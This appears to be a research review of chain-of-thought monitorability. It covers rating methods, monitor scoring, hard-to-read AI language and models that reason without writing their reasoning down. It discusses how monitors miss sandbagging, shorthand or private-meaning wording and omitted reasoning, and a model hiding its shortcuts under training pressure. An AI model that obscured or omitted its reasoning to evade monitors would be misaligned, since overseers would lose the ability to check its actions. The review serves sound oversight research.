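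### Rating legibility and coverage

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model rate reasoning traces from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the person who wrote the prompt could follow the trace, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. They rated only traces that led to correct answers on hard problems. On easy problems, a trace may be a justification the model added afterwards, and a trace from a failed attempt may be hard to follow because the reasoning itself was muddled.

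On the legibility scale, a trace written entirely in a different language from the prompt scores 0, the same as gibberish, and a trace that mixes languages scores 2. This makes sense if the first person to check the trace is the one who asked the question. But a clear Chinese solution to an English question gets 0 for legibility and can still get 4 for coverage, because a translator would find every step there. A low legibility score therefore doesn't show that a multilingual monitor would fail. Emmons and colleagues treat their human-centred measure as a lower bound on monitorability in general.

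To check the rater, they deliberately damaged good traces by encoding the text, translating it into an invented language, swapping in nonsense words and changing language every few words. Legibility fell to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. Removing paragraphs lowered coverage but often left legibility high, as it should. The edits they describe include "flowery" prose but no slang or telegraphic notes, so the check doesn't show whether the rater would mark down text that is casual but clear.

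They then rated five models, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rater. Scores are percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

Even the lowest average legibility score is 3.89 out of 4, equivalent to about one trace in nine losing a single point. No trace scored below 2. The rater deducted points for circular or convoluted reasoning, not for strange vocabulary. With scores this close to the maximum, the measure can detect serious deterioration but is of little use for detecting smaller differences.

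R1's score of 99.2% is also hard to reconcile with Jose's 2025 ratings, which put R1 close to R1-Zero in illegibility. The two studies used different rubrics, and Jose's judge looked for meaningless text, so the ratings may not measure the same thing. Neither kind of rating reliably detects private meanings, because a rater could easily misunderstand a fluent sentence about "watchers" and still give it the top score.

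### Whether a weaker model can use the trace

Instead of asking a judge for an opinion, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether a weak model could make use of a strong model's trace. They gave the weak model a growing portion of the trace, let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens, and checked its answer each time. If $\mu(x)$ is the weak models' accuracy after reading the first $x$ per cent, the main score, first-order transfer utility, is the average over all the portions $X$:

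$$\text{transfer utility} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu(x)$$

In a simplified case, the weak model receives 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the trace. If it fails on the first two portions and succeeds on the other three, the trace scores 3/5, or 0.6. If it succeeds only with the whole trace, the score is 0.2. The researchers used steps of 2%.

The researchers collected 84,396 traces, one from each of 12 open models on each of 7,033 questions (5,000 in competition maths, 448 in graduate-level science and 1,585 from the law school admission test). The weak readers were Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. For transfer utility, the researchers kept only problems that all the large models had solved, so they calculated that score from fewer than the full 84,396 traces.

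A trace with the answer in its first line would score very well even if it contained no explanation. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only portions in which the correct answer had not yet appeared. The ranking of models stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84. A second score measures how evenly the weak model's first successes are spread along the trace.

More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for length. Better reasoners may leave out steps that a weaker reader needs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits this pattern: it was the most accurate model (81%) but ranked 11th of 12 in transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth in accuracy and third in transfer utility. Across the paper's overall ranking of the 12 models,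 the rank correlation between the two measures is only about −0.17.

The published 95% interval for the correlation of −0.39 runs from −0.42 to −0.36. That is far too narrow for a claim about models in general, and presumably reflects the large number of traces. If we treat the 12 models as the sample, the interval is roughly −0.79 to +0.24, so another dozen models might show no such pattern.

Transfer utility helped predict how well weak monitors could verify traces in maths and logic. The effect was weaker for traces that depend on facts, probably because a small model can redo a calculation when every step is written out, but can't check a claim about a chemical without the relevant facts, however clearly the claim is written.

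None of these results isolates the effect of register, because the traces also differed in length. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens per trace and ranked 7th in transfer utility, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and ranked 2nd. The long traces gave the weak reader more steps, but also more repetition. A person with an hour to review fifty traces might well prefer Gemma's.

### The monitorability score

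Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, scored the monitor's verdicts directly. Their tests at OpenAI come in three types. One plants a hint or other influence and asks whether the monitor can detect its effect. Another uses problems with few possible solutions and asks which steps the model took. The last asks the monitor to predict a property of the outcome, such as whether the model cheated. The score, which they call g-mean², is the product that Xiong and colleagues also used:

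$$\text{score} = \text{true-positive rate} \times \text{true-negative rate}$$

The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. The score is the product of the two rates, so a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of real cases in ordinary prose and passes 95% of harmless ones. The model then starts writing in shorthand, and the monitor catches only 70%, with no change in false alarms:

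$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855 \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad 0.70 \times 0.95 = 0.665$$

The score alone doesn't show which kind of error increased. If the monitor still caught 90% but passed only 74% of harmless traces, perhaps because slang kept triggering it, the score would be almost the same (0.666). The share of missed cases triples in the first case, while reviewers get many more false alarms in the second, so anyone comparing registers should report both rates.

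*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a low score also has two possible explanations. The trace may lack the relevant information, or it may contain the information in a form the monitor can't read. Not every omission matters, though. If a model omits a step such as "2 × 2 = 4" from a long multiplication, a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation.

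Chance can also distort the monitor's score. In the planted-influence tests, the researchers run each question 30 times with the influence and 30 times without, then compare how often the behaviour occurs. They used to keep every question where the behaviour was more common with the influence. But even if the influence has no effect, this happens about half the time by chance, and the monitor then loses points for missing an effect that doesn't exist.

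This caused a false alarm at OpenAI. In a test of sandbagging (deliberately giving wrong answers), monitorability seemed to drop late in a training run because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and many of the remaining wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the influence had a real effect, and calculate the score from the other 40%. They still require a positive effect in that second part, so a little selection remains. A comparison of registers could go wrong in the same way. If a style made a model harder to sway, the score would mostly reflect noise, and the model would look less monitorable.

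### Why people find AI-written language hard to read

Human reviewers have trouble with more than slang and shorthand. In October 2026, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, measured features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading. They include:

- rare word combinations
- long distances between grammatically related words
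- three or more nouns in a row
- nouns used as verbs ("calendar it")
- lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one ("is_file() swallows that and returns False")
- relative clauses without "that" or "which", as in "the house the contractors built"

The researchers collected chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models. All nine of the frontier or near-frontier models used rare word combinations and inanimate subjects more often than human writers did. Most also put more distance between grammatically linked words and stacked more nouns together. The human comparison is rough in places. For chat, it used film and television subtitles, which are unlikely to resemble conversations with an assistant.

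In their other, tighter comparison, they machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. If an odd construction disappears, the model had a more ordinary way to say the same thing. Most of the difficult features became less common after translation, especially in chat and coding. Translation software tends to produce common phrases, so some of this reduction would happen with any text. But the Llama models' wording changed much less, which suggests that the software doesn't explain the whole reduction. Within the Olmo family, the effect was larger in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, and larger still in the reasoning model.

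To test one possible cause, Clark and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn structured data into sentences, with a penalty for length. Each sentence had a longer and a shorter correct version, such as with and without an optional "that". When nothing limited how far the model could move from its starting point, any length penalty made it choose the shorter version almost every time, whereas human speakers vary the choice by context. The effect spread to other phrases with an optional "that", but to only one of four unrelated constructions. So a length penalty can make grammar denser, though this small experiment can't show that it did so in the commercial models.

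The study counted features that make text hard to read, but it did not test how well readers understood the text. It covers chats, coding sessions and essays, not hidden reasoning traces. Traces may be harder to read, because developers have less reason to make them pleasant to read than replies, but this is a guess.

The paper weakens the case for focusing monitoring mainly on casual text, because professional-sounding text can also be hard to understand. An example from its opening, "reader-patience budget", takes longer to work out than "people will get bored". The trend is also mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and in eight of those the 95% intervals did not overlap.

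### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Translation, a glossary or a better monitor can help with strange wording, but they can't help if the model did the reasoning without writing it down. The trace may then be short, grammatical and entirely clear while omitting that reasoning.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), OpenAI studied two indirect measures of how easily a model can be monitored through its reasoning trace. The first is how well the model reasons without a written trace. The second is controllability, or how well it follows instructions about what its trace should look like. Models reasoned better without a trace when their base model had lower perplexity, meaning it was better at predicting text. Some architecture changes also improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other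 models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

The measure of reasoning without a trace seems the more informative of the two. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability across 12 models depended on the instruction and the monitoring test, so a model that can write in lowercase on request may not be harder to monitor.

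In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The work comes from the UK AI Security Institute. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. (These times measure how hard the problems are, not how long the model took.)

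That weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument that sufficiently hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. The argument may still be right, but for this kind of maths, a problem now has to take a student more than 40 minutes, up from 6, to count as sufficiently hard. Many harmful actions take less planning than that, although skill at maths is only a rough guide to how well a model could plan other things without writing out its reasoning.

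A model that can reason silently won't necessarily do so when it is free to write, but Astra seems to, at least sometimes. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that it did not intend this.

Architecture could make the problem worse. A looped language model sends each token through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes the next word. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared two such models at different loop depths on eight tasks. Across 32 comparisons between four loops and eight, changes in monitorability were not significantly correlated with changes in trace length (0.25 and 0.17 in two analyses). With so few comparisons, the analyses could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, a trace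 can apparently become more or less useful to a monitor while staying about the same length, so counting tokens can't replace testing the monitor.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites a press report that Astra is a looped model. According to Mills, OpenAI disputes reporting that a new technique made Astra's reasoning less transparent.

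A developer who sees a monitor getting worse can check whether the cause is the style of the traces or missing reasoning. The developer can give a sample of traces to strong readers who know the languages and the subject, ask them for a plain version, and have the monitor judge that version alongside the original. If the monitor's catch rate recovers, style was at least part of the problem. If it doesn't, and the readers also can't find the steps that led to the answer, the trace probably never contained the reasoning, and rewording it won't help. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends something similar on a larger scale. It breaks trace monitoring into a chain of five conditions, each with its own indicator, and uses the earliest unmet condition to locate where monitoring first failed.

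### What to do about register

The most useful precaution is to test the monitor separately on each register. Return to the monitor that catches 90% of bad cases in ordinary prose but 70% in shorthand. If only a tenth of the bad cases in the test are in shorthand, its overall catch rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.88$$

When the monitor passes 95% of harmless traces, its score drops slightly, from 0.855 to 0.836. But on the shorthand traces alone, it misses three times as many cases as before.

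A test set for a monitor can start with traces already known to be harmful or harmless, each rewritten as formal prose, casual prose, shorthand and mixed languages. Someone needs to check that every harmful trace keeps its incriminating sentence and that no harmless trace gains one. About 60 harmful cases per register give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the monitor's detection rate from 90% to 70%. The harmless cases matter as much, and should include many with alarming slang, such as "nuke the cache". Rewrites tend to be neater than real shorthand, so the set should also include some natural traces.

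Summaries and paraphrases make odd text easier to read, but they should accompany the original, never replace it. If a model uses "watchers" with a private meaning, a paraphraser may change it to "observers", another ordinary word that further hides that meaning. Worse, a model asked to tidy up gibberish may produce a fluent sentence with no basis in the trace. Roytburg and colleagues excluded GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their APIs return only summaries of the reasoning, and the style of a summary does not indicate the style of the original trace.

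Another option is to ask the model what an unclear phrase means. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint or done "something sketchy". This made the models easier to monitor, especially when they had done little reasoning the first time. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not its new reasoning trace, so a model's explanation of its own shorthand deserves some suspicion. The researchers call these results preliminary.

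Rewarding tidy traces in training risks making the model disclose less, as in the Google run where pressure on the reasoning made the model mention fewer of its shortcuts. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on traces for this reason. A small amount of pressure may do little harm. OpenAI accidentally let graders see the traces during some of its reinforcement learning, and found no clear loss of monitorability afterwards. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

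The lack of a clear loss after accidental training on reasoning traces is a poor reason to train on them deliberately. It is safer to use legibility ratings to check a model before release than to reward it during training. If the final answer needs to look professional, the developer can train the answer's style without training the reasoning trace.
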